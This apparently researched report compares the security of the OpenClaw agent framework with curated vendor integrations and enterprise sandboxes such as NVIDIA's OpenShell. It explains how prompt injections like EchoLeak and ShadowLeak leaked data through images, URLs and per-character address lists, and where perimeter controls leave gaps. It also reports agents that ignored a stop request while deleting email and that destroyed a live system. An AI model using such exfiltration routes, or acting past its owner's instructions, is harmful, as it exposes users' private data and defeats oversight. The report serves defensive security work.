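Akhond and colleagues distinguish ordinary lapses from problems in the way agents work. Problems with secrets, networks, resources and monitoring make up 18 per cent of the instances and have well-known remedies, such as spending limits and better logs. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. A cap on tokens would have prevented this.

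Access, injection and execution account for 64 per cent of the reported problems. These are harder to repair because the agent uses its permissions by choosing tools, and outside text can influence that choice. According to the researchers, exposure often results from the other problems. This breakdown suggests that better housekeeping alone would leave most of the reported problems in place, although the breakdown depends on how the researchers grouped them.

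Reddit users also proposed protections. The researchers took 543 suggestions from 315 comments and sorted them into seven kinds. The most common was to limit the agent's access (27 per cent), for example by giving it a GitHub token that can only propose code changes. Isolating the agent from the rest of the computer came next (17 per cent), followed by monitoring (14 per cent) and care with skills and plugins (12 per cent). Human approval, limits on network access and safer handling of keys each made up about 10 per cent.

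Akhond and colleagues argue that users recommend these measures so often because OpenClaw leaves too many of them to its owners. This is plausible because many protections are off by default. But a measure's popularity on Reddit doesn't show that it works, and the study didn't test any of the measures.

In the study, a weakness label means that a report contained evidence of a problem. The researchers did not confirm that an attacker could use it. Reddit posts supplied 329 of the 521 instances, so the percentages reflect what users noticed or worried about more than what developers found in the code. The study does not cover companies' private installations. An issue marked "closed" may not have been fixed.

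The filtering could have missed many posts about security. To check, the researchers read 200 randomly chosen posts that both models had rejected and found none that concerned security. With a sample of that size, up to about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 24,000 discarded posts could still be relevant, or as many as 360, so the researchers are right to call their counts a lower bound.

### Stopping old flaws from coming back

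After repairing a flaw, OpenClaw's developers try to find other code with the same mistake and to stop anyone from reintroducing it. They use regression rules, each of which describes a pattern of unsafe code. A program called OpenGrep checks every proposed change against the rules and warns the developers of any match. By about May 2026, OpenClaw had 148 rules, each linked to an advisory, another report or a finding from code review.

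The developers prefer a few precise rules because false alarms would lead the team to ignore the warnings. The rules work best on mistakes that look the same each time, such as a path check that skips symbolic links. They are less useful when two pieces of code are each reasonable but make different assumptions, as happened with the mismatched environment settings. OpenClaw also runs CodeQL, which analyses the code more deeply but is slower and produces more false alarms.

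Shared code, such as the fs-safe library, does more to remove the cause of these problems. But moving existing code to a shared library takes time, and each move can break something that used to work.

Much of this work falls to maintainers, most of whom have day jobs, according to Steinberger. One other employee of the OpenClaw Foundation now shares the release work with him, and Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub. The workload is still heavy. AISLE counted 3,400 proposed changes waiting for review in February. According to OpenClaw, one later release combined 922 proposed changes from 241 contributors.

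AI helps with some of this work. OpenClaw uses ClawSweeper to sort issues and proposed changes, and OpenAI has provided Codex Security to find and fix flaws. But so far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. VulnCheck tracked Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in widely used software, and by 9 November 2026 had counted 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Some repairs may have gone unrecorded, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

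Researchers disagree about how well AI can write the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few patches met that standard. The models often closed some routes and left others open, which is also how local repairs have failed in OpenClaw.

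Trail of Bits says the benchmark by Mierczuk and two colleagues at 1Password misrepresents AI patching, and cites patches from its consulting work and Patch the Planet. The results may differ partly because Trail of Bits has engineers who work with a project's maintainers. Mierczuk and colleagues also conclude that AI patching needs skilled supervision, and neither side's evidence suggests that a project could leave its security repairs to an unsupervised AI agent.

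### From a repair to an updated installation

A fix protects owners only after they install it. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, OpenClaw released the fix for CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that let a malicious page take over a gateway, on 30 January. Owners had four days to install it before the details became public on 3 February.

Official records sometimes appear weeks after a flaw is repaired. OpenClaw repaired the sandbox file error in version 2026.3.31, but its CVE record dates from 20 April. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026) covers a flaw that let attackers get around the limit on password guesses. The same version repaired that flaw, but the record appeared on 23 April. A delay gives owners time to update, but attackers can study a repair as soon as it appears in OpenClaw's public code. A company that relies on CVE records to find outdated software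 would have had no warning for about three weeks.

There is little direct evidence of how many installations are out of date. The internet scans that found exposed gateways did not report their versions. SecurityWeek (2026) cites a scan that the company Censys ran on 31 January, a day after the fix for CVE-2026-25253 came out. Many of the gateways it found had probably not yet been updated, but the scan can't show how many, or how long their owners took to update them.

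User accounts explain why some owners delay updates. Remote OpenClaw's *OpenClaw Update Survival Guide* says that version 2026.3.2 changed the default from all tools on to all tools off, so agents could no longer send email or read calendars after the update. Winstand, in *I read the 35-comment OpenClaw upgrade meltdown so you don’t have to*, reports that experienced users in a Reddit discussion advised others to stay on a fixed version, turn off automatic updates and test scheduled jobs after each upgrade. The faulty April releases gave them further reason for caution. The advice is sensible for keeping an agent working, but following it also delays security fixes. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither shows how common the practice is.

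OpenClaw offers a slower release channel called extended-stable. Each month the developers take an older version and add security and reliability fixes from later releases, but no new features. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* introduced the first of these, version 2026.6.33, which builds on 2026.6.11. Owners get fewer surprises, but the maintainers have more work because they must adapt the fixes to older code.

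ClawBeat calls version 2026.7.33 a long-term support (LTS) release, but OpenClaw describes its extended-stable channel only as a step towards long-term support. The project promises to support each version on the channel until the next monthly one, and for at least a month, whereas long-term support for other software often lasts for years. Owners therefore still have to update about once a month to keep receiving fixes. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's *Release policy* limits the channel to the gateway, official plugins and Docker images, which leaves out the phone and desktop apps.

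The developers have also tried to make updates less likely to fail. A full check before a release includes nine combinations of installing and upgrading the gateway on Linux, Windows and macOS, and a failed check can stop publication. Known malware in third-party packages delays a release, but known vulnerabilities never do, and OpenClaw fixes them afterwards. This policy gets OpenClaw's own fixes out sooner, but a new version can contain a weakness the developers already know about.

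Undoing a bad update may also be harder than it used to be. OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades* explains that an older version of OpenClaw cannot open a database written by a newer one, which prevents the old version from damaging new data. But an owner going back may have to restore a backup from before the update, losing whatever the agent has recorded since.

### Problems that no update can remove

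Faster updates would help only with bugs, where OpenClaw does something its developers did not intend. Prompt injection and the dangers of broad access have different causes.

| Problem | Example | What can reduce it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in the code | A stranger takes over a username on the allowlist | A corrected check and an update | Installations without the update, and similar mistakes elsewhere |
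| Prompt injection | An email persuades the agent to send invoices to a stranger | Better models, labels on outside text, separate reader agents | Some messages will still mislead the model |
| Access the owner wants | An agent with permission to send email replies to the wrong client | Narrower permissions, drafts, approvals, a sandbox | Any harm the agent can do within its permissions |

A developer who corrects an allowlist can add a test that confirms it rejects a username, both now and after later changes. No equivalent test exists for prompt injection, because nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a model. Known defences make successful attacks rarer or limit the damage, and the strictest also restrict what an owner can ask the agent to do. SecurityWeek describes the problem as unsolved across the industry, so switching to another framework would not avoid it.

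The risks of broad access come from features that work as intended. Penligent, a security vendor, points out that OpenClaw gives an installed plugin the same trust as any other program on the gateway's machine. A plugin that reads files or runs commands is therefore using rights the owner granted, and the maintainers do not count this as a vulnerability, although a malicious plugin can do the same things.

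The number of published advisories is therefore a poor measure of an owner's overall risk. OpenClaw does not claim that fixing every published flaw would make an agent safe, and it declined to promise "risk-free agents" in its security roadmap.

Owners can reduce the remaining risk by giving the agent less access, but this makes it less useful. Version 2026.3.2 made agents safer by switching off their tools, and the people who relied on those agents saw this as a fault. Most of them presumably switched the tools back on, since an assistant that can't read a calendar or send an email can't do the work they installed it for.

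## Curated integrations as an alternative

Choosing an agent's permissions takes knowledge that many owners don't have, so several companies offer to do it for them. In a curated integration, a provider builds or reviews the agent's connection to a service and limits it to a fixed set of actions. The provider also keeps the access tokens and can withdraw a faulty connection for all its customers at once.

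The automation company Zapier sells connections of this kind. *The 6 best OpenClaw alternatives for enterprise in 2026* (Akkawi, 2026), a post on Zapier's blog, contrasts them with giving keys directly to OpenClaw, where any skill on the machine can read the keys. With Zapier, the agent requests an action and Zapier logs in to the service on its behalf. The post promotes a product, but Auth0 made the same point about OpenClaw's key file.

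With curated integrations, the provider adds a check between the model and the mail service. The model returns a tool call, such as "create a draft", with a recipient and some text. The provider confirms that the action is on its list and that the user has allowed it. It then adds the access token, forwards the request to the mail service, and passes the result back to the model without the token.

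OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how ChatGPT handles credentials. OpenAI stores an encrypted long-lived credential and uses it to obtain a short-lived token when a call needs one. It keeps the token in memory only for the length of the call. A prompt injection therefore can't make the model reveal the token, though it can still make the model use it.

### The morning's email with narrower permissions

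Suppose the user from the earlier example connects the same accounts through a provider. The agent can read mail, create drafts, and change the time of a calendar event or the due date of a task. It has no command line or web browser.

The agent reads the new messages, including the client's and the stranger's. It proposes moving the project review to Thursday, and the provider shows the user the change and waits for confirmation. Changing the due date in the tracker needs a second confirmation. The agent has no action for archiving the newsletters, so the user gets a list of suggestions.

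If the stranger's email misleads the model, the agent can still find last month's invoices and put them in a draft addressed to the stranger. But the draft stays in the mailbox until the user sends or deletes it.

Gmail's own scope for drafts also allows sending, but a provider that holds the token itself can offer the agent the draft action alone.

The table shows how these permissions apply to failures described earlier, all of which could happen to an agent with full access to a mailbox and a command line.

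| Earlier failure | With narrow permissions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses an instruction and deletes hundreds of emails | Impossible | No action deletes mail |
| A disguised command gets past the command filter | Impossible | The agent has no command line |
| A skill reads the file of stored keys | Impossible | The tokens are on the provider's servers |
| An email asks the agent to send invoices to a stranger | Smaller | The agent can only write a draft |
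| "Dan" asks for the customer list | Smaller | The user sees the reply first, though Dan may fool the user too |
| The agent misreads the day the client proposed | Smaller | The user can catch the mistake when confirming |
| An email plants a false address in the agent's memory | Remains | The agent still reads the email and keeps notes |

The user no longer runs a gateway that an attacker could take over, but a flaw in the provider's service could expose all of its customers.

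Narrow permissions also have to be set correctly. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* cites a Financial Times report that a person at Amazon Web Services gave an AI agent the wrong permissions. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A provider that sets permissions once for many customers can test them more carefully than most owners can, but its mistakes affect more customers.

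Companies that use ChatGPT can also limit the inputs to an action. According to OpenAI, an administrator can restrict an email tool to sending only to approved domains or searching only messages from approved senders. Software enforces these limits, so a misled model can't override them. The sending limit would stop invoices from going to an unfamiliar address. The search limit would keep a stranger's email out of the results, but it would also hide a message from a new client.

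### Dots, Muse and Cowork

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each run a personal assistant that uses curated connections, and each also lets the assistant work outside them.

OpenAI's assistants, called dots, keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works in the apps the user connects. Users can write rules for it, and a separate check runs before it acts.

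OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that, depending on the account, users can have ChatGPT ask every time before using a connected app, only before making changes, or only before higher-risk actions. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, editing or deleting a record, changing who can see a file and buying something. For some apps, users can also choose "Allow all actions", which OpenAI labels as carrying elevated risk. The whitepaper says ChatGPT requires confirmation before changing anything in an outside service, but also describes settings that let administrators relax this rule.

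OpenAI doesn't review every connection either. Companies can add custom apps, which OpenAI says it "does not vet or certify", although it screens their instructions and blocks known malicious domains. Listed apps can also gain new actions. When an administrator turns on all of an app's actions, a preselected setting also turns on any added later, unless the administrator changes it to review them first.

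Since 2 December 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords stored in 1Password. This protects the password, but a signed-in browser can still usually do anything on the site that the user can. OpenAI also says its protections against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

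Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta worked with each service provider to build Muse's first connectors and wrote instructions for using them. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user. One part of the machine holds the agent, its tools and the user's working files, and the other holds credentials and safety programs, so the agent never handles a real key.

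Everything the agent sends out passes through a program called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises each outgoing action.

Meta published this account on the day Muse launched, but Sheasha is frank about the limits, writing that letting the software run unattended with employees' inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Sheasha also writes that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. Meta pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, so it evidently expects some to succeed. Muse can also write its own connectors to services that Meta doesn't cover. These connectors give users more choice but lack the work that Meta and the service provider put into official ones.

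Anthropic's Cowork works with files on the user's computer and with connected services, and the user chooses which folders and connectors it can access. By default, Cowork's side panel approves actions automatically, with Claude screening its own actions and pausing when one needs the user's approval. Users can instead approve every action themselves or skip approvals, but Anthropic warns that nothing automatically checks the agent's actions if they skip approvals.

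Cowork can also operate the computer directly by clicking and typing. Anthropic advises particular caution with this feature because it lacks the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. The Cloud Security Alliance says that connectors have all of the user's permissions in the connected service, so a connector that can post to Slack gives an attacker a way to send data out. It recommends making connectors read-only by default.

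### Attacks through reviewed connections

A provider can check that a mail connector works as intended, but not that every email it will deliver is trustworthy. Two attacks in 2025 showed how this can be exploited, and the vulnerabilities they used have since been fixed.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. They sent a user an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

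The attack didn't require the user to click on anything. It got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections and sent the data through a Microsoft service on the list of places from which images could load. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

ShadowLeak, a vulnerability that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent collect personal details from the mailbox and open a web address that contained them. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, security software on the user's computer or company network could not detect it.

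Both agents read the email through an official connection with a valid token. Neither attack needed permission to send or delete mail, so read-only access would not have stopped them. The agent in the example above can read mail safely only because it can't open web pages.

OpenAI responded to ShadowLeak by stopping ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. In January 2026, Radware described a way around this, which OpenAI had fixed in December 2025. The attacker supplied a list of addresses, each standing for one character, and the agent leaked the data one character at a time by opening the matching addresses. OpenAI now lets an agent fetch an address automatically only if a separate web index has already found it on the public web. It says such addresses are much less likely to contain a user's private data.

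OpenAI also offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web and other services (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It reached company accounts in February and personal accounts in June. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, it blocks the route by which data leaves and does not try to catch the malicious text. Lockdown Mode applies more broadly the fix that Willison observed vendors making one product at a time. In November, however, Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass and a Claude Dispatch Flaw* (2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found a way to bypass it.

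Other vendors had similar problems in 2026. In January, the month Cowork was released, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account (Security Boulevard, *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, 2026). Cowork's network limits allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own servers, much as EchoLeak's data left through Microsoft's.

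Perplexity Computer, another vendor-run assistant, has more than 400 connectors and a model that scans incoming text for attacks. The security vendor Adversa AI reports in *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks* that instructions in a calendar invitation got past that scan. It rates the product's isolation much more highly, and reports that independent researchers found no credentials in the sandbox where the agent runs code.

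Vendor products also have ordinary software flaws. In July, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a flaw that let an attacker create malicious agents with a single phishing link. Digital Matters reports that a browser extension could control Claude's desktop app through Dispatch, the feature for sending it tasks from a phone. Both flaws resemble CVE-2026-25253, the OpenClaw flaw that let a web page take over a gateway.

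Better models help here, as they do in OpenClaw, but progress is uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for attacks typed directly into a chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how connectors bring in text. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for agent security.

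Curation makes the biggest difference once somebody has found a flaw. Microsoft and OpenAI repaired EchoLeak and ShadowLeak on their own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, whereas people who run OpenClaw remain exposed until they update. If an app turns out to be malicious, OpenAI can also disable it immediately, remove it from the directory and notify the companies affected. But customers can't repair a vendor's product themselves, and Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak after Aim Security reported it.

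### The case for open frameworks

Outsiders can inspect an open framework's code, which let Suwansathit and colleagues trace OpenClaw's flaws to their causes. They couldn't have done this with Muse or Dots. Advisory counts are a poor way to compare the two kinds of system. A company that fixes a flaw on its own servers doesn't have to publish a notice, so OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories partly reflect its openness.

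An owner can also choose the model, whereas a vendor normally chooses one for everyone. OpenClaw works with models from many companies and can run Codex or Claude's agent software as a plugin. Shan and colleagues found that models differed greatly in how many attacks they stopped, so an owner can gain a good deal of security by switching to a more resistant model, but can also pick one of the least resistant.

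Keeping data local is a weaker reason for most people to run their own framework, since a hosted model already receives the emails that the agent opens. An owner who runs a model at home can keep everything on their own machine, but the small models that fit on home computers tend to be worse at resisting hostile instructions. Running the framework locally does let the owner monitor its traffic. Traffic from an attack like ShadowLeak would pass through the owner's network, where a proxy could record or block it.

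Open frameworks can also connect to tools that no provider supports, such as a company's old database or a program someone wrote for themselves. Plugins connect OpenClaw to messaging networks that its developers never added. This advantage matters less for common services, because Zapier alone connects to more than 10,000 apps.

Relying on one provider carries a lasting risk that it will drop a connector, raise its price or close an account, and a user whose tokens and memories are on its servers may find it hard to leave. OpenClaw's developers argue that a foundation with "sponsors rather than owners" protects users from a change in any one company's interests. The argument is reasonable, although several of the sponsors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, sell competing assistants.

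A central store of tokens is also a more valuable target than one person's laptop. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens that Drift, a sales chat service, held for its customers, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The customers hadn't mishandled their own keys. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that OpenAI leaves users to weigh the tradeoffs when deciding what information to give its agent. Some of ChatGPT's connectors also copy text from a user's documents into a search index on OpenAI's servers, so a thief could be after that text as well as the tokens, though OpenAI encrypts both. A break-in at a well-defended provider is probably less likely than malware on a given home computer, but it would affect far more people.

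Open frameworks can adopt parts of the curated design without a central provider. OpenClaw can run coding work on a temporary cloud machine that holds no lasting credentials, while the keys stay at the gateway. Its developers write that with placeholder keys turned on, "a fully compromised agent context holds nothing worth exfiltrating", but this is true of passwords at most, because the context window may also contain the owner's private email.

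### Comparing the two kinds of system

Much of the discussion about relative safety is based on impressions. Axios quotes Gael Breton, co-founder of the marketing company Authority Hacker, who wrote that Dispatch could do 90 per cent of what OpenClaw does "in a 90% more secure way". Breton gave no measurements. A fair test would run the same model on the same mailbox against the same attacks, once through OpenClaw and once through a vendor's connectors.

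The study by Wang, Gao and colleagues comes closest to testing curated integrations among the tests described earlier. KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's commercial version of OpenClaw, carried out more of the attacks than OpenClaw when both ran on the same model. A company's involvement therefore doesn't by itself make an agent safer. But KimiClaw also had looser control over tools, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant limited to a few reviewed actions.

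The evidence on narrow permissions is more direct. *Where the check lives* (2026), a November blog post, summarises tests of CapScope, a system from Peking University that creates an agent's permissions outside the text the model reads. With an ordinary list of forbidden actions, 46 of 75 injected attacks succeeded (61 per cent). With CapScope's permissions, only 3 did (4 per cent), but the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145. These results support limiting what an agent can do, but they don't show that a vendor has to set the limits, since an open framework could use the same method.

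An owner can also combine the two approaches. Akkawi suggests keeping OpenClaw for personal projects and sending any action in a business app through Zapier. The agent would then have no access to the tokens, and the owner could disconnect every service in one place. However, Zapier controls only the actions that pass through it. If OpenClaw reads a client's email through Zapier and can still run any command on the owner's computer, a hostile message could make it copy that email to another server without using Zapier again.

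## Enterprise security perimeters as an alternative

An organisation can close that gap by controlling every route out of the agent's machine, whichever program uses it. An enterprise security perimeter is a set of controls on identity, network, data and logging that an organisation enforces outside the agent. Its designers assume that someone will eventually mislead the model, so they put these controls where neither the model nor the framework can change them.

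An attacker who exploited CVE-2026-25253 could use OpenClaw's gateway to switch off its safeguards. If a separate system had enforced those safeguards, the attacker would have needed a second login to remove them.

### The layers of a perimeter

The outermost layer is a separate identity for each agent. Microsoft (2026) describes this approach for Scout, an always-on work assistant that it introduced in June and built with OpenClaw's technology. Every Scout agent has its own account in Entra, Microsoft's directory of the people and programs in an organisation. A personal OpenClaw agent typically works through its owner's accounts, so it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the owner or the agent deleted a file. With separate accounts, an administrator can tell the two apart in the records and disable the agent without locking the employee out.

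Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself limit what the agent can do. If the agent's account has full access to the employee's mailbox, a misled agent can do as much damage as it could through the employee's own account.

A stolen credential that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that works until somebody notices the theft. Microsoft limits Scout's credentials to the task at hand and keeps them out of logs. These measures do little against prompt injection, because a misled agent acts while its credentials are still valid.

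The agent also needs an isolated machine or container. A container uses fewer resources, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. Either one keeps the agent out of files that nobody has shared with it.

Next, the organisation blocks all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. This removes many of the routes a misled agent could use to send data to an attacker, including requests to web addresses that contain stolen text. It does not stop data from being sent through a service on the list.

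Checks for sensitive data cover some of the remaining routes. Microsoft says that Purview, its data protection software, applies a company's rules before Scout sends or writes anything. Such software typically relies on labels people have attached to documents and on recognisable patterns, such as card numbers. It might therefore miss an unlabelled invoice or the model's reworded summary of one.

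Logs and a way to shut the agent down limit how long a failure lasts. Summer Yue had to run to her computer because her agent kept deleting email after she told it to stop. An administrator who can disable the agent's account or destroy its container does not need the agent to read a message in order to stop it.

### How NVIDIA's OpenShell enforces a policy

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's example of how to build such a perimeter. According to NVIDIA's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization*, NemoClaw uses one command to install OpenClaw, a secure environment called OpenShell and NVIDIA's Nemotron models, with stricter defaults than OpenClaw's own. OpenShell enforces the settings that NemoClaw supplies.

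OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes. A control program creates the sandboxes, holds credentials and applies policies. NVIDIA calls this program a gateway, but it is separate from OpenClaw's gateway. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes four layers of protection.

| Layer | Default | Can an operator change it while the sandbox runs? | How the protection can fail |
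|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Refuses every connection that the policy does not list | Yes | Rules on individual web requests only log violations until someone switches on blocking |
| Files | System folders are read-only, the agent's working folders are writable, and most others are out of reach | No | If the kernel does not support these limits, the sandbox starts without them and records a warning |
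| Processes | The agent has no administrator rights and cannot make risky requests to the kernel | No | An unknown kernel flaw could still allow an escape |
| Model access | The control program adds the model provider's key outside the sandbox | Yes | An operator who lists the provider's address in the network policy opens a way around this |

The network layer does the most to prevent data theft. Each OpenShell sandbox has a private network whose only exit leads to a proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy settings has no other route out. In contrast, some traffic can bypass OpenClaw's Proxyline.

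When a program opens a connection, the proxy uses the kernel to identify the program. It allows the connection only if the policy lists that program together with the destination, so a policy can let a mail tool reach the mail service while blocking a downloaded script. The proxy also takes a fingerprint of each program's file the first time the program connects, and refuses later connections if the file has changed.

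The proxy then looks up the destination's IP address and rejects internal addresses that the policy does not declare. It always blocks the range that cloud providers use for their metadata services. If the operator has asked for closer inspection, the proxy decrypts the traffic and checks each request's method (such as read or delete) and path (the part of the web address that specifies what is being requested). It can then also replace a placeholder with the real key, as OpenClaw's optional key proxy does.

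If the agent tries to connect to a destination that is not on the list, OpenShell blocks it and shows the request to a human operator. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so one careless approval can leave a destination open for weeks. Operators are as likely to tire of these requests as owners are to tire of exec approvals.

Two settings can make a policy look stricter than it is. Unless the operator specifies the type of traffic, the proxy checks only the program and the destination, then lets any data through. Even with inspection on, it records requests that break the rules but still forwards them until the operator switches from "audit" to "enforce". NVIDIA sensibly recommends starting in audit mode to find out which requests the agent needs to make, but the rules won't block an attack if the operator never makes the switch.

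NemoClaw keeps its main policy in one text file, with optional presets alongside it. The policy sets which folders the agent may use, which destinations each program may reach and which kinds of request are permitted. NVIDIA's *How do I define an AI agent's security policy in a file* (2026) points out that a security team can review changes to this file as programmers review changes to code. A reviewer could then notice a new destination or a rule left in audit mode. OpenClaw's owners, by contrast, rarely have a second person to check their settings.

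NVIDIA released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March 2026. *What Is NemoClaw*, a guide from that spring, reports that NVIDIA did not consider it ready for production and intended it for evaluation and early testing. NVIDIA has published a version of its security guide for running Hermes Agent in NemoClaw.

OpenShell was also limited at first. In April, NVIDIA's *About Gateways and Sandboxes* described its cloud version as suitable for individuals but not yet for teams that share access. NVIDIA's security guide does cover shared installations and recommends a company login system for them. By October, Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, was presenting OpenShell as a way to govern OpenClaw agents, according to Hof's (2026) KubeCon report, *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents*.

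### The morning's email inside a perimeter

Suppose an employee asks a company-run agent to sort the morning's email, reschedule the project review if the client has asked to, and update the task tracker. The agent has its own account, which can access the employee's mailbox, calendar and tasks. The network policy lists the mail, calendar and tracker services and the company's chat system. Requests to the model go through OpenShell's control program.

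The agent can do the whole job because every service it needs is on the list. But if the client's email links to an agenda on the client's own website, the agent cannot open the agenda until an operator approves the address.

The stranger's email about last month's invoices is also in the inbox. The table shows what would happen if it misled the model.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
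| Upload the invoices to an unfamiliar website | The proxy refuses the connection |
| Open a web address that contains details from the invoices | The proxy refuses the connection |
| Run a downloaded program that sends the invoices elsewhere | The proxy refuses the connection |
| Email the invoices to the stranger | The email goes out unless a rule blocks sending |
| Invite the stranger to a meeting and put the details in its description | The calendar service sends the invitation |
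| Put the details in a tracker comment that outside users can read | The comment appears |
| Save the stranger's address in memory as the accounts contact | The agent saves it without needing a connection |

The perimeter stops the first three attempts whatever the model does, even if the attacker has found a new flaw in OpenClaw's command filter, provided OpenShell itself is not compromised. A standard OpenClaw installation would allow all three.

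A company can also use OpenShell to let an agent write Gmail drafts but not send messages, as long as the operator has turned on both inspection and blocking. A Gmail token cannot set this limit, but OpenShell can because Gmail uses different API paths for creating a draft and for sending a message.

The calendar is harder to control this way. Moving the project review and adding a stranger to it are both edits to an event, and they can use the same method and path. They differ in the request body, which contains the new time or the guest's address. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests check the method and path, so they would treat both edits alike. NVIDIA's own guide warns that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path".

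The company could forbid invitations to anyone outside it. This would stop the leak but also prevent the agent from inviting the client to the new meeting. A list of approved contacts would be a better compromise, though someone would have to add each new client. Otherwise, the company has to rely on a data check detecting the invoice details, or on an employee checking the guest list before approving the change.

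EchoLeak and the attack on Cowork also sent data out through permitted services. The Cowork attack uploaded data to the attacker's Anthropic account. OpenShell would probably have stopped that upload, because the agent cannot contact the model provider directly and OpenShell's control program attaches the company's own key to requests for the model. This protection disappears if an operator adds the provider to the list of permitted destinations, which NVIDIA specifically warns against.

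A perimeter also cannot check whether a permitted action is correct. If the agent misreads the client's email and moves the review to Tuesday, every layer will allow the change. Axios cites Meta's in-house agent as evidence that agents built for companies can still go wrong. That agent caused a security incident by posting bad advice on an internal forum.

### NanoClaw, OpenClaw Enterprise and Autopilot

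NanoClaw runs a personal agent inside a container, which is one layer of the perimeter. If a hostile instruction reaches the agent, the agent should therefore be able to access only the folders the owner has shared with the container.

A container does less to limit what the agent does with its accounts. If the owner has given the agent a mail token, it can send mail from inside the container. It can also use its memory there, which helps explain why the memory attack that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues demonstrated in July worked on NanoClaw as well as OpenClaw. Containers can also normally contact any address on the internet unless someone restricts them.

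Lin (2026) describes OpenClaw Enterprise as a system for managing many agents that belong to different people. OpenAI began the project and gave it to the OpenClaw Foundation, which develops it with Red Hat and NVIDIA. The system places firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, and adds sandboxing, detailed permissions, reviews by language models and records of what agents do. It is free, and companies run it on their own machines and can replace the model, sandbox or agent software with one they choose.

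With users separated in this way, a company does not need a separate OpenClaw gateway for each group of people who do not trust one another. *Multi-User OpenClaw*, from the United Nations University, describes another solution, which turns OpenClaw into a service for a whole organisation without changing its code. Leaving the code unchanged should make it easier to install OpenClaw's frequent security fixes.

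Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that the ordinary version of OpenClaw has also gained role-based permissions, stronger sandboxing and better auditing. These features help a team whose members make mistakes, but they are less useful against an attacker who has taken over the gateway, because the gateway is part of the framework they are meant to restrain.

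OpenAI already uses OpenClaw agents with full access to its code and plugins, according to Lin. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer praising an agent called Androidclaw, which can trace a reported bug, write a fix and merge it into the company's code. This is good evidence that an agent can still be useful inside a company's controls. It is little evidence of security, because an agent that can merge code could do serious harm without contacting an unapproved address.

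Microsoft Autopilot is the closest of these systems to a finished commercial product. OpenClaw confirms that Microsoft built Autopilot on its framework. An Autopilot agent watches a user's messages, follows up on commitments and runs recurring tasks in Outlook, Teams and other programs. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) explains that each agent has its own identity and cloud computer and works within the permissions the company has set.

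Administrators decide who can have an agent, whether it may also run on employees' managed computers, and whether its actions need approval. They can see Autopilot's usage, its cost and the tools it uses most. Microsoft demonstrated an agent that filled in an expense claim on a website and checked with the user before submitting it. If an administrator has chosen automatic approval, the user may lose that chance to catch a mistake.

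Microsoft's June announcement of Scout, the first agent of this type, gives more detail about security than its November post on Autopilot. In the November post, Microsoft confirms the separate identity and the administrators' controls but does not mention the Purview checks. A company that depends on those checks should confirm that they cover Autopilot before connecting it to sensitive data.

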